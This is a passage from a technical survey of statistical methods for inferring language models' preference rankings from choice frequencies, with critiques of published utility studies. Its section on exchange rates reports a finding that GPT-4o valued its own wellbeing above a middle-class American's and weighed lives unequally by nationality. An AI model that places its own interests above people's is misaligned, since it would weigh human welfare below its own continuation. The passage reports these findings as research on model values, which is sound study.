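Some distributions match on every menu even though no single swap turns one into the other. Caradonna and Turansick give an example with six alternatives, in which each distribution draws three orderings equally often:

| First distribution | After one swap | Second distribution |
|---|---|---|
| abcdef | abefcd | abefcd |
| baefcd | bacdef | bacdfe |
| cdbafe | cdbafe | cdbaef |

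The first two orderings both have a and b at the top, so the first step swaps the rankings below those two between the orderings. The new second ordering and the third then have the same top four alternatives, in different arrangements, so the second step swaps the last two places between them. Neither step changes a choice probability on any menu, but after both steps none of the three original orderings remains.

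Caradonna and Turansick prove that whenever two distributions over orderings give the same choice probabilities on all menus, some series of these swaps leads from one to the other. A swap may move only part of an ordering's weight. An evaluator who has found one fitting distribution can therefore reach all the others by swapping the lower parts of orderings, as long as no weight becomes negative.

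### Counting what the choices leave open

With four alternatives, there are fewer independent choice probabilities than independent weights on the orderings. A menu of k alternatives has k − 1 independent choice probabilities, since all k must sum to 1. The six pairs, four menus of three and one menu of four therefore have 6 + 8 + 3 = 17 in total. The 24 orderings have 23 independent weights, since the weights must also sum to 1.

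| Alternatives | Numbers from pairs | Numbers from all menus | Free weights on orderings | Left open by all menus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 17 | 23 | 6 |
| 5 | 10 | 49 | 119 | 70 |
| 7 | 21 | 321 | 5,039 | 4,718 |

With four alternatives, the choice frequencies leave six numbers undetermined, one for each possible top pair, like t in Fishburn's example. The last column gives the general case, but data at the edge of what a mixture allows can leave less undetermined. For example, if a model always follows the ordering abcd, its choice frequencies fully determine the distribution.

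An evaluator can't in general calculate one probability in the table from the others, although a mixture limits the range of each. Chang and colleagues prove that the pairwise probabilities a mixture can produce vary in as many independent directions as there are pairs. *The limits of identification in discrete choice* (Chambers and Turansick, 2025) gives the corresponding result for all menus.

They use it to work out how much an evaluator would have to assume to make the distribution identified. Suppose the evaluator decides in advance that certain orderings never occur. If the choice probabilities from all menus are always to fix the weights of the remaining orderings, then with n alternatives, the number that remain can be at most

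$$(n-2)\,2^{n-1}+2$$

For four alternatives, the limit is 18 of the 24 orderings. If all four orderings with a and b in the top two places were possible, Fishburn's example would apply, so the evaluator must exclude at least one of them. The same holds for the other five top pairs, so the evaluator must exclude at least six orderings in total. Excluding one from each group is enough, because the totals in each group's two-by-two table then determine the other three cells.

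In the general proof, a link is added from the empty menu back to the full one, so that each ordering forms a loop in the network of menus. If the evaluator allows more orderings than the network has independent loops, some nonzero combination of the orderings' loops cancels out, and probability can move between those orderings without changing any flow.

The limit quickly becomes more restrictive as the number of alternatives grows. With five alternatives, the evaluator can keep at most 50 of the 120 orderings, and with seven, at most 322 of 5,040. Chambers and Turansick calculate that with nine, the evaluator must exclude more than 99.5% of orderings.

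Keeping the number of orderings below the limit isn't enough either, since Fishburn's example needs only four. Whether the frequencies fix the distribution depends on which orderings remain. Chambers and Turansick show that a distribution over the n orderings that start at different points of one fixed cycle, such as abcd, bcda, cdab and dabc, is always identified. Particular kinds of choice allow more natural restrictions. For gambles, one such restriction is that the chooser ranks them by expected utility, which is the starting point of Lin's *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026).

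### Consequences for language models

For a language model that answers immediately, the simplest hypothesis is that each alternative has the same logit on every menu. Softmax would then give every ordering a positive weight. Turansick proves that choice probabilities of this form make every polynomial positive, so with four or more alternatives, the latent distribution would not be unique.

Suppose the logits, divided by the temperature and exponentiated, are in the ratio 8:4:2:1 for a, b, c and d. Adding independent Gumbel noise to the logits gives abcd a probability of 8/15 × 4/7 × 2/3, or about 0.203, which makes it the most common ordering. But an evaluator can move all of badc's weight to bacd, and the same amount from abcd to abdc:

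| Ordering | Fixed logits with Gumbel noise | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| abcd | 0.203 | 0.139 |
| abdc | 0.102 | 0.166 |
| bacd | 0.129 | 0.194 |
| badc | 0.065 | 0 |

The other 20 orderings keep their weights, and the choice probabilities on all eleven menus stay the same. The most common ordering is now bacd, even though the model still picks a over b two-thirds of the time. So even with perfect data from every menu, the evaluator can't tell which ordering the model draws most often.

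With equal logits, the model picks every alternative on a menu equally often. The Gumbel description gives each of the 24 orderings of four alternatives a weight of 1/24. But the same frequencies also result from giving 12 orderings a weight of 1/12 each. One such set contains abcd and badc, which reverse both the top two and the bottom two alternatives, and a pair related in the same way for each of the other five possible top twos. The 12 orderings left out would also produce these frequencies. From the same data, one evaluator could report that the model has no settled ranking and another that it has exactly 12.

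The portfolio experiments of Buchanan and Foster showed that real models don't keep the same logits across menus. This removes the guarantee that every polynomial is positive, but it doesn't make the distribution over orderings unique. If a model's choices fail the mixture test, no distribution over orderings fits them. If they pass and every polynomial is positive, many distributions fit, regardless of how the model produced the choices.

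Most evaluations of language models use only pairs of options, which constrain the distribution over orderings far less than data that also include larger sets. In the moral comparisons of Wasson and colleagues, each set of choices supplied 21 choice frequencies to determine 5,039 free weights on orderings. Where a mixture of orderings fitted, their search could show that suitable weights existed, but not which weights the model used, if it used any.

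The simplex method, a standard way to do such a search, stops at a solution that gives positive weight to no more orderings than there are equations. Here there are 22 equations, one for each pair and one that makes the weights sum to 1, so the solution would include at most 22 of the 5,040 orderings, even if the model drew from all of them. A reader could easily mistake this short list for the model's full range of moral views, when its length comes from the method of calculation.

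Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026) avoid this mistake in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, which tests 20 models on sets of five gambles. Their definition of the mixture model requires only that at least one suitable distribution exists, and they say they aim to measure the consistency of a model's output, not to recover a "cognitive process" behind it. With five gambles, pairwise choices supply only 10 numbers, while a distribution over orderings has 119 free weights, so passing the test couldn't support a stronger claim.

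Chawla and colleagues found that several latent orderings predict models' choices better than a single ordering does. This doesn't rule out that orderings other than those in the best-fitting mixture would predict the choices equally well.

Collecting every menu is rarely practical. The 18 watches that Chang and colleagues used have 262,125 menus of two or more, and they tested only about 3% of them. All the menus together would give about 2.1 million independent choice frequencies, a tiny fraction of the number of orderings. Even if a mixture of orderings had fitted the data, the weights of individual orderings would have been almost entirely undetermined. An evaluator can still calculate the range of values that a quantity takes across all the fitting distributions, as Sher and colleagues do with linear programming, and some of these ranges are narrow enough to be useful.

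## What the frequencies still establish

Even when many distributions over preference orderings fit a model's choices, some claims about the orderings have the same probability under all of them, and other claims have a probability within a limited range. Without further assumptions, an evaluator can state only the lowest and highest probability of a claim under the distributions that fit.

### One comparison or several at once

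The choice frequencies determine whether any claim about a single pair is true. If a model picks a over b 95% of the time and some mixture of orderings fits its choices, then a ranks above b in 95% of the orderings it draws, because the model picks a exactly when it draws an ordering with a above b.

Pairwise choices also determine each alternative's average position, which is one plus the sum of the probabilities that each other alternative beats it. In the first section's example, the model picks a over b with probability 0.70, b over c with 0.55 and a over c with 0.45. The average positions are 1.85 for a, 2.00 for c and 2.15 for b under every distribution that fits these probabilities. Sher and colleagues note that choices from every menu also determine how often each alternative comes first, second, third and so on.

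A *joint claim* says that several comparisons hold in the same draw, and the frequencies usually give only a range for it. Suppose a model picks a over b 95% of the time and c over d 90% of the time. The first comparison fails in 5% of draws and the second in 10%. If they never fail together, at least one fails in 15% of draws, so both hold in 85%. If the second fails whenever the first does, both hold in 90%. In general, with probabilities p and q,

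$$\max(0,\;p+q-1)\;\le\;P(\text{both hold})\;\le\;\min(p,q)$$

Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, traces bounds of this kind to work by Hoeffding and Fréchet in the 1940s and 1950s.

When both probabilities are one half, the range runs from 0 to 1/2. Fishburn's first chooser is at 1/2 and his second is at 0.

Multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.855 in the first case and 0.25 in Fishburn's. This product is the probability that the model gives both answers when asked two separate questions, if it draws a new ordering for each. For the product to also equal the share of orderings in which both comparisons hold, the two preferences must be statistically independent, and we can't tell from these frequencies whether they are.

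### The linear programme

For more complicated claims, a computer can find the range. Sher and colleagues treat the weight of each ordering, ν(π), as an unknown. If X is the set of orderings for which the claim is true, the computer finds the smallest and largest possible values of

$$\sum_{\pi\in X}\nu(\pi)$$

subject to two requirements. The weights must be non-negative and sum to 1, and they must reproduce every observed choice probability through the formula in the first section.

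This is a *linear programme*, because the objective and the constraints are all weighted sums of the unknowns, and standard software can solve it. The set X could contain only the ordering abcd, all orderings that put a in the top two, or all orderings that rank a above b above c. Every value between the minimum and the maximum is also possible, because some mixture of the two extreme distributions produces it.

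The linear programme gives the range of 0.25 to 0.45 for the weight of abc in the first section's example. The formula for two comparisons gives the same minimum but a maximum of 0.55. The linear programme's maximum is lower because abc also requires a over c.

Extra data don't always narrow the range of weights a ranking could have. Suppose the model always prefers a and b to c and d, and picks a over b 95% of the time and c over d 90% of the time. Even with the choice probabilities from all eleven menus, the weight of the ranking abcd can be anything from 0.85 to 0.90.

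### Why long rankings are hard to establish

Suppose a model picks a over b, b over c and c over d 90% of the time each. A draw differs from abcd only if at least one of these comparisons fails. Each fails in 10% of draws, so at most 30% of draws differ, and abcd has a weight of at least 0.7.

The other three pairs may not raise this minimum. If the model picks the earlier letter 90% of the time in all six pairs, both of these distributions fit:

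| Ordering | Lowest weight on abcd | Highest weight on abcd |
|---|---|---|
| abcd | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| bcda | 0.1 | 0 |
| acdb | 0.1 | 0 |
| abdc | 0.1 | 0 |
| dcba | 0 | 0.1 |

In the first distribution, a, b and c each take a turn at the bottom, and every pair is reversed in exactly one of the three turns. The same construction works for longer lists. Each extra alternative needs another turn, which takes more weight from the main ordering:

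| Alternatives | Minimum weight if every pair is at 0.90 | Minimum weight if every pair is at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| 7 | 0.40 | 0.94 |
| 11 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 18 | 0 | 0.83 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.51 |

With eleven alternatives, a model could pick the earlier letter 90% of the time in all 55 pairs without ever drawing the alphabetical ordering. The strict test for a single moral ranking required 90% agreement on every pair of seven wrongs. Even if a mixture of rankings also fits the choices, passing that test guarantees only that the model draws this ranking at least 40% of the time. Claims about fewer alternatives are safer. With every pair at 90%, the model ranks any given three alternatives in alphabetical order in at least 80% of draws, however long the full list is.

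These guarantees also depend on the temperature. For immediate answers, lowering it from 1 to 0.5 raises a choice probability of 0.90 to about 0.99, which raises the minimum weight of abcd from 0.70 to 0.96. The model's scores for the answers haven't changed, so the higher minimum isn't evidence of a firmer ranking.

### Predicting choices from a new menu

Evaluators often ask a model about pairs and then want to know what it would pick from a longer list. A prediction about the longer list is also a joint claim, because the model picks a from {a, b, c} only if it draws an ordering with a above both b and c.

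Suppose the model picks each option half the time in every pair. An even mix of the rankings bac and cab produces these choices, and with this mix the model never picks a from all three options. The even mix of abc and cba from the previous section produces the same pairwise choices, but the model then picks a from all three half the time. It can't pick a more often than that, because it picks a over b only half the time. So even with perfect pairwise data, the probability of picking a from all three could be anywhere from 0 to 1/2.

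The range can be wide even when the pairwise preferences are strong. Suppose a beats each of ten rivals 90% of the time. If each rival ranks first in 10% of draws and a always ranks second, the model never picks a from the full menu of eleven.

In other cases, the bounds answer a practical question. For the first section's example, the linear programme gives these ranges:

| Alternative | Chance of being picked from {a, b, c} |
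|---|---|
| a | 0.25 to 0.45 |
| b | 0.10 to 0.30 |
| c | 0.25 to 0.45 |

The evaluator can't tell whether a or c is the most likely pick, but can rule out b. Option b gets at most 30% of the picks, while a and c together get at least 70%, so at least one of them must get 35% or more. This holds even though the model usually picks b over c when they are the only two options.

Kitamura and Stoye (2019), in *Nonparametric Counterfactuals in Random Utility Models*, prove that bounds from this method are the best possible without further information. They credit the economist Charles Manski with the earlier version for finite lists of options. They note that predictions for two unseen menus can restrict each other, so an evaluator who needs both should calculate them together.

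The linear programme becomes impractical when there are too many orderings to list. Kono and colleagues avoid listing them for one kind of incomplete data, in which the choice frequencies of some alternatives are always missing. In their example, a government knows how many commuters take the bus or the train, but not how many of the rest walk and how many drive. The simplest bounds on driving run from zero to everyone who doesn't use public transport. Kono and colleagues narrow these bounds by requiring that some mixture of orderings fit all the choices.

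The calculation uses the network of menus from the previous section. A choice probability is a sum of flows along the network's links, so fast network-flow algorithms can find the bounds. This method doesn't work for a claim such as "a over b and c over d", because the flows don't show which links belong to the same ordering.

### Allowing for sampling error

The ranges so far assume that the evaluator knows the choice probabilities exactly. With estimated frequencies, a simple way to allow for error is to give each frequency its own confidence interval and use the least favourable ends. For two pairs, 97.5% intervals ensure that both contain the true probabilities at least about 95% of the time. If the observed frequencies are 0.95 and 0.90, the range for the joint claim becomes:

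| Answers per pair | Range for "a over b and c over d" |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.39 to 0.98 |
| 200 | 0.75 to 0.94 |
| 2,000 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| Exact probabilities | 0.85 to 0.90 |

With 20 answers per pair, most of the width comes from sampling error, but by 2,000, more than half comes from the lack of identification.

When a claim involves many frequencies, this method gives wider intervals than necessary because it allows for errors in all of them at once. Molinari gives the example of a regression with ten coefficients, where a 95% interval for one coefficient extends 1.96 standard errors either way, but an interval derived from a joint confidence region for all ten extends 4.28.

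Putting the observed frequencies straight into the linear programme isn't a safe alternative. Budanova and Mbakop (2026), in *Inference on Linear Programs via Feasibility Testing*, point out that the programme may have no solution for the sample even when it has one for the true probabilities. They add that a larger sample doesn't always fix this. The standard bootstrap can also fail, because the programme's minimum and maximum don't always change smoothly with the frequencies.

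Budanova and Mbakop instead test whether the data are compatible with each possible value of the minimum or maximum. The confidence interval consists of the values that the test doesn't reject. Existing tests can give very wide intervals, so the two authors add estimated limits on the unknowns, which narrows the intervals considerably in their simulations. *The Linear Programming Approach to Partially Identified Models* (2025) presents a method that runs 100 to 10,000 times faster than methods based on repeated tests.

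An evaluator of orderings has an easier problem than the general one, because whether abcd puts a above b is known in advance and only the choice frequencies need estimating. *Inference for Large-Scale Linear Systems with Known Coefficients* (2020) covers this case, with random utility as one of its examples. The R package lpinfer can be used for this kind of problem. *When does IV identification not restrict outcomes?* (2024) used it to calculate a confidence interval for the share of a population that responds in particular ways.

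### When no mixture fits

All of these bounds require that some mixture of orderings fits the true choice probabilities. If none does, the linear programme has no solution and gives no range.

The bounds can also mislead when a mixture only just fits. Suppose a model picks x over y, y over z and z over x with the same probability. The weight of xyz then has these limits:

| Probability of each choice | Weight of xyz |
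|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 to 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.20 to 0.40 |
| 0.65 | 0.30 to 0.35 |
| 2/3 | exactly 1/3 |
| Above 2/3 | no mixture fits |

The range is narrowest just before the hypothesis fails. At 0.30 to 0.35, a small change in the choices would rule out every mixture, but an evaluator might think the data were unusually informative about the model's rankings. Molinari also warns that a wrong assumption can make the bounds spuriously precise in other partially identified models. An evaluator should therefore report the result of the mixture test, and how close the choices came to failing it, alongside any bounds.

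If the test rejects every mixture of orderings, the choice frequencies still predict the model's choices under the same prompts and settings. The evaluator can say that the model picks a over b 95% of the time, but not that 95% of its orderings put a above b.

The majority choices may still fit a single ordering, as they did in many of the moral comparisons. The evaluator can then report that ranking as a summary of which option the model usually chooses from each pair. If the majorities form a cycle, the evaluator can report which options are in it and how large each majority is, since a cycle of 51% majorities matters less than one of 95% majorities.

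The evaluator can also report the size of the departure, measured by the distance from the observed frequencies to the closest mixture. To calculate a confidence interval for this distance, Chang and colleagues resample the data many times and record how far the resampled frequencies are from the observed ones. They add the 95th percentile of these differences to the estimated distance for the upper limit and subtract it for the lower one. This works because moving the frequencies by some amount can't change their distance from the set of mixtures by more than that amount. The interval is wider than necessary, but it remains valid at the edges and corners of the set, where a more precise two-sided interval may not be.

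Distances are comparable only between models that answered the same menus, because each added menu can increase the total. The same distance can also come from small errors on thousands of menus or large errors on a few, so it helps to list the menus that fit worst.

An evaluator shouldn't present the weights of the closest mixture as the model's rankings. The mixture's choice probabilities differ from the model's, and other sets of weights usually give the same probabilities as the mixture.

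## What fitting a utility model adds to the data

Most evaluators fit a model that gives each alternative a number, its *utility*, and predicts every choice probability from those numbers. This produces a single answer where the linear programme gives a range, but the extra precision comes from the model's assumptions rather than from the choices.

### Thurstone's model and the Bradley–Terry model

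In the version of Thurstone's model that evaluators use, the utility U(x) of each alternative varies from one choice to the next. It follows a bell curve with mean μ_x and standard deviation σ_x, and the chooser picks the alternative with the higher utility. The model assumes that the utilities of different alternatives are independent, which gives

$$P(x\text{ over }y)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

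Here Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. If both standard deviations are 1, an alternative wins 76% of the time when its mean is higher by 1, and 92% of the time when its mean is higher by 2.

The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, gives each alternative a single score u:

$$P(x\text{ over }y)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u(x)-u(y))}}$$

The Bradley–Terry model is the softmax model with fixed logits, applied to pairs. In practice, it is hard to distinguish from Thurstone's model with equal standard deviations. If x beats y 84% of the time and y beats z 84% of the time, Thurstone's model predicts that x beats z 97.7% of the time, and the Bradley–Terry model predicts 96.5%. Twenty answers per pair are too few to tell which prediction is more accurate.

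Both are random utility models, but they allow far fewer patterns of choice than a general mixture of orderings. In any pair, the alternative with the higher mean or score is chosen more than half the time, so the majority choices cannot form a cycle.

### Zero points, units and variances

Only differences between means affect the predictions, so adding 5 to every mean doesn't change them. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation doesn't change them either, so the evaluator has to choose a zero point and a unit. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) sets the average utility to zero, while *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) sets the utility of the outcome "no change" to zero. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) fixes every standard deviation at 1, which sets the unit but also assumes that every item is equally noisy.

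A utility gap is measured in units of the model's own noise, so its size depends on more than how much the model cares. If a model answers immediately and its logits fit the Bradley–Terry model, halving the temperature doubles every gap, even though the logits are unchanged. This is consistent with the high correlations that Mazeika and colleagues found between utilities at different temperatures, because doubling every gap doesn't change a correlation.

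The standard deviations are harder to interpret than the means. Suppose x has a mean of 2, and y has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The probability of choosing x over y is 92% if x's standard deviation is 1, but only 74% if it is 3. A large standard deviation moves all of an alternative's choice probabilities towards one half. The model might value that alternative differently from one draw to the next, but an ambiguous description or a position effect could also produce a large standard deviation.

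The snack experiment in Si's paper shows this ambiguity. A single list of scores with equal noise couldn't explain why people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time but over fruit snacks only 61%. Thurstone's model can, if fruit snacks have a standard deviation about 18 times that of the two chocolates. The fitted standard deviation is the same whether some people love fruit snacks and others hate them, or everyone finds them hard to compare with chocolate.

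### A scale for 500 outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues published the best-known use of Thurstone's model on language models in February 2025. They fitted it to 18 open-weight and 5 proprietary models, using 500 outcomes that ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. The models included Llama 2, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2, all released in 2024 or earlier, so the results describe systems several generations old.

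Mazeika and colleagues asked about each selected pair ten times in each order at a temperature of 1. They started with a random set of pairs in which each outcome appeared twice and fitted the model to the answers. They then added as many as 500 new pairs of outcomes whose fitted means were close and which had appeared in few comparisons, fitted the model again and repeated the process. In total, they used 8,965 pairs, about 7% of those possible, to estimate 1,000 parameters, a mean and a variance for each outcome.

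They then tested the fitted utilities on randomly chosen held-out pairs. For GPT-4o, the outcome with the higher mean utility was the model's majority choice in 92.0% of these pairs. When they put random answers through the same procedure, the accuracy was 50.3%. GPT-4o also gave its more common answer 90.3% of the time on average, compared with 58.7% for random answers. The figure for random answers is above 50% because twenty tosses of a fair coin rarely split ten to ten.

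Accuracy rose with the models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while the chance that three randomly chosen outcomes formed a cycle fell. Mazeika and colleagues report that this chance was below 1% for the largest models. It seems to have been higher for GPT-4o, since they give the logarithm of its cycle probability as −1.61. That means a probability of about 2.5% if the logarithm is to base ten, and more if it is to base e or 2.

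Mazeika and colleagues found that the average utilities remained highly correlated with the originals under many superficial changes, including translations, rephrasings, labels such as "Red" and "Blue", and long software-engineering logs placed before the question. GPT-4o's utilities were more sensitive to the number of answers per prompt than to the temperature.

The researchers also looked for utilities inside the models by training linear probes, which compute weighted sums of a model's internal activations, to predict the mean and variance of each outcome's utility. With Llama 3.2 1B, the probes predicted choices little better than chance, but with Llama 3.3 70B they were nearly as accurate as the fitted utilities. This suggests that the larger model's activations contain information about how it ranks outcomes on average. But the probes were trained to output independent utilities,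 so their accuracy doesn't rule out that this average combines several different rankings.

### What held-out accuracy measures

Held-out accuracy is a good test of whether a model's majority choices follow a common ranking. Random answers fail it, as would a model whose preferences formed many cycles. But under Thurstone's model, the majority choice depends only on which option has the higher mean, so the 500 fitted variances have no effect on the predictions being scored.

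Accuracy also doesn't show whether the predicted probabilities are right. Like Buchanan and Foster's consistency score, it depends only on majority choices, so it can reach 100% even if no random utility model, including Thurstone's, fits the language model's choice probabilities. Comparing predicted and observed frequencies on held-out pairs would be a stricter test.

The result also depends on which outcomes are in the set. Many random pairs from the 500 outcomes are easy, such as a choice between an asteroid impact and a ceramic mug. The adaptive procedure fits the utility model mostly to close pairs, but accuracy is measured on random ones. An evaluator who wants to know how a language model ranks similar outcomes should therefore report accuracy separately for close pairs.

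*Incoherent Values?* (2026) tests coherence differently. It starts with the outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues, removes eight of their thirty categories, and builds ladders of graded versions of the rest. A ladder can show whether preferences change sensibly as one property of an outcome increases, which a random pair of unrelated outcomes can't.

### What independence supplies

Assuming independence has a larger effect on claims about several preferences at once. Fishburn's two choosers always pick a or b over c or d, and each picks a over b half the time and c over d half the time. Thurstone's model reproduces this if a and b share one mean and c and d share a much lower one. With a gap of 10 between the means and standard deviations of 1, c would beat a less than once in a trillion choices.

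Since the four utilities are independent, whether a beats b has no bearing on whether c beats d. The chance of both is therefore 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/4:

| | Mixture of abcd and badc | Thurstone's model | Mixture of abdc and bacd |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| c over d | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| a or b over c or d | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both a over b and c over d | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |

No held-out pair can distinguish the three, because they predict the same frequencies for every pair. Larger menus can't distinguish them either. An evaluator who fitted Thurstone's model would report 1/4 and could predict answers to new questions very accurately, but the choices would be consistent with any value from 0 to 1/2.

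The same thing happens whenever two comparisons have no alternative in common. For the previous section's frequencies of 95% and 90%, Thurstone's model and the Bradley–Terry model both give exactly 0.855 instead of a range from 0.85 to 0.90, because both have independent noise.

The independence assumption can also hide opposing views. Suppose a language model draws the rankings abc and cba equally often. It picks each option half the time in every pair, so Thurstone's model fits if all three means are equal. An evaluator would probably conclude that the language model is indifferent. Because the means are equal, the pairwise choices can't determine the standard deviations. But whatever their values, the fitted model picks b from all three options at least a quarter of the time, while the language model never does.

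A version of Thurstone's model that allows correlated utilities could represent these opposing views, but estimating the correlations would require choices from larger menus.

### The same scale in other contexts

Later studies support the claim that models have a broad average ranking, but its finer details are less stable. Trhlik and colleagues used 50 outcomes similar to those of Mazeika and colleagues, and asked five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Small 4, to choose between the outcomes in every pair. They did this in five contexts. One was the usual neutral question, and the other four asked the model to choose while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models could reason for up to 768 tokens before answering.

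The rankings of all 50 outcomes had an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But about 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts, and the correlations were lower within some categories. For outcomes about saving human lives, the correlation between Qwen's two most different contexts was only 0.42. The overall correlation is high partly because nuclear war ranks near the bottom in every context.

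Some of these changes affect conclusions about safety. The outcomes being ranked included preventing one death in each of seven world regions. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above six of these seven outcomes. It ranked it above two of them when writing a video script and above none in the other three contexts. Apart from Reddit, the neutral question produced the rankings that differed most from those in other contexts, so an evaluator can't treat it as an average of how the model behaves elsewhere.

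*How AI Systems Think About Education* (Autenrieth, 2026) applies the same method to GPT-5.1 in a narrower field. A panel of experts helped develop 48 principles for educational AI, and Autenrieth wrote three scenarios for each: one that followed the principle, one that was neutral and one that contradicted it. GPT-5.1 compared all 10,296 pairs of scenarios ten times, with half the comparisons in each order. Only 22 of 10,000 sampled triples of scenarios formed a cycle, whereas random answers would produce about 2,500.

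The fitted utilities matched the majority choice in 92.79% of pairs. Autenrieth computed this figure on the pairs used to fit the model, so it isn't held-out accuracy. But there were about 36 pairs for each free parameter, so overfitting is unlikely to explain much of the result. Automatic adaptation for people with visual impairments had the highest utility, and portraying Western culture as superior had the lowest.

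Autenrieth also concludes that GPT-5.1 takes clear positions where the experts disagree. Scenarios about emotions won 60% of their comparisons, the most of any topic, although the experts were split on whether AI should play an emotional role. This win rate combines scenarios that follow a principle with ones that contradict it, so a topic can score well because its contradicting scenarios are mild. The utilities of individual scenarios are better evidence of GPT-5.1's positions. For example, separating facts from opinions had a utility of 5.15, and false balance had a utility of −6.28.

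### Exchange rates and prices

The most striking results from Mazeika and colleagues are exchange rates. For each good, such as lives saved in a particular country, they fitted the utility of different quantities N to a curve:

$$U(N)=a\ln N+b$$

*Utility Engineering* calculated how much of one good had the same utility as a given amount of another. For GPT-4o, one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives, and one atheist life was worth about ten Christian lives. GPT-4o also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

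These exchange rates don't depend on the zero point or unit of the utility scale, because two equal utilities stay equal when every utility is shifted or rescaled. But they are very sensitive to the slope a. If two goods have the same slope and one has utility higher by g at equal quantities, the exchange rate is e^(g/a).

Suppose g is 0.46 and every standard deviation is 1. The model then picks a life in the favoured country over a life in the other one 63% of the time. The exchange rate depends on how strongly it prefers saving ten people to saving one:

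| Slope a | Picks ten lives over one in the same country | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 63% | 10 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 79% | 2.5 to 1 |
| 1 | 95% | 1.6 to 1 |

A rate of ten to one can therefore come from a mild preference between countries combined with an equally mild preference for saving more people. In the first row, if the preference between countries fell from 63% to 56%, the rate would fall from 10 to about 3. This helps explain how rankings can be stable while exchange rates aren't. Fitted utilities tend to rise with the number of people saved. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, the rank correlation between utility and the number saved averaged 0.9998 within each religion, species or country, but this doesn't show how steeply utility rises.

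It is also unclear what the models were comparing. The prompt has the model choose which of two states of the world it would prefer, without making clear that choosing to save one group means letting the other die. A statement that GPT-4o would trade ten American lives for one Japanese life therefore describes a decision that the experiment never offered it. News that someone recovered from an illness may also suggest that more people were ill than the model had assumed. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They note that each model can assume its own background state of the world, so one that believes cancer has already been cured may give little value to a cure, but they say they found little distortion in practice.

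Trhlik and colleagues found that, for the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. For comparisons between human lives and money, the ratio was about 1.9. Sampling error accounts for some of this variation, because the highest of five noisy estimates will exceed the lowest even if the true rate is the same in every context.

Their rates also differ from those of Mazeika and colleagues. Each is one outcome's utility divided by another's, so it depends on having set "no change" to zero. Raising an outcome's utility from 0.1 to 0.2 halves any ratio with that utility in the denominator, but it changes the choice probabilities by less than three percentage points when the standard deviations are 1. This may be why the most extreme 5% of pairs varied by a factor of 38 or more. The comparisons with money are more reliable, as long as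 the sums of money have utilities well away from zero.

The hotel study by Reusens and colleagues uses a logit model in which a room's utility is a weighted sum of its features. The price a language model would pay for a feature is that feature's weight divided by the weight on price, so the unit of utility cancels out. Without information about the user, Llama 3.3 70B would pay HK$1,874 a night for access to the hotel club and GPT-4o would pay HK$1,349, compared with HK$437 for the human guests in an earlier study by Masiero and colleagues.

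These prices depended heavily on how the prompt described the features. Removing the mention of breakfast and evening cocktails reduced Llama's price for the club to HK$864. Adding a sentence or two about famous people's boats and beautiful sunsets roughly doubled Gemini 3.1 Pro's price for a harbour view and more than quadrupled the other two models' prices. Some of this is reasonable, since a club with free cocktails is worth more than one without. But the estimates are prices for particular descriptions, so a hotel could raise them by writing more appealing ones.

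Prices can also be impossible to estimate when a model is very consistent. When Reusens and colleagues described the user as a student on a budget, Gemini always chose the cheaper room. A logit model can measure the trade-off between price and comfort only if some choices go the other way, so it could not estimate prices from these answers.

### When one scale is enough

An evaluator needs only the average ranking for many purposes, such as finding the outcomes a model likes least or checking whether training has moved a particular outcome up the list. For these purposes, it doesn't matter whether the model draws from one ranking or several. A single scale can also be fitted without asking about every pair. Mazeika and colleagues collected 20 answers for each of 8,965 pairs, or about 180,000 answers per model, whereas covering every pair would have taken almost 2.5 million. The number of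 possible orderings of 500 outcomes has more than 1,100 digits, so no feasible amount of data could determine a distribution over them.

Chawla and colleagues found that several score lists predict choices better than one, so a single scale does leave out some predictable structure. Whether that matters depends on the conclusion:

| Conclusion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| A model's preferences rarely form cycles | Majority choices |
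| A model usually prefers one outcome to another | The choice frequency, or the order of the means for an untested pair |
| Two models have similar values | Means, with any zero point and unit |
| A model values gambles at their expected utility | Meaningful distances between means |
| One life is worth ten others | A reliable curve for each good and a clear question |
| A model's values vary widely | Evidence that the fitted variance reflects values rather than other noise |
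| Two preferences tend to occur together | Independence, or data about how the utilities are related |

Most of the other results from Mazeika and colleagues depend only on the mean utilities. They found that the utilities of more capable models were more alike, and that these models gave lower utility to outcomes in which an AI gains coercive power. Both findings would still hold if each model turned out to have several rankings, because they are about averages.

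Their experiment with gambles is the best evidence that distances between the means are also informative. They compared the utility of a gamble, such as a 50% chance of $100, with the average utility of its possible results. The two were closer in more capable models. There would be little reason to expect this if the distances were arbitrary, although less noisy choices in those models could explain part of the improvement.

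An evaluator who wants to make a claim about several preferences together can check how much the claim depends on the independence assumption. To do this, they can choose a handful of alternatives, collect frequencies for every pair, and run the linear programme from the previous section alongside the fitted model. If the programme gives a range of 0.85 to 0.90 and Thurstone's model gives 0.855, the assumption makes little difference. If the range is 0 to 1/2 and the model gives 1/4, the evaluator should report the range.

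## Data that would narrow the possibilities

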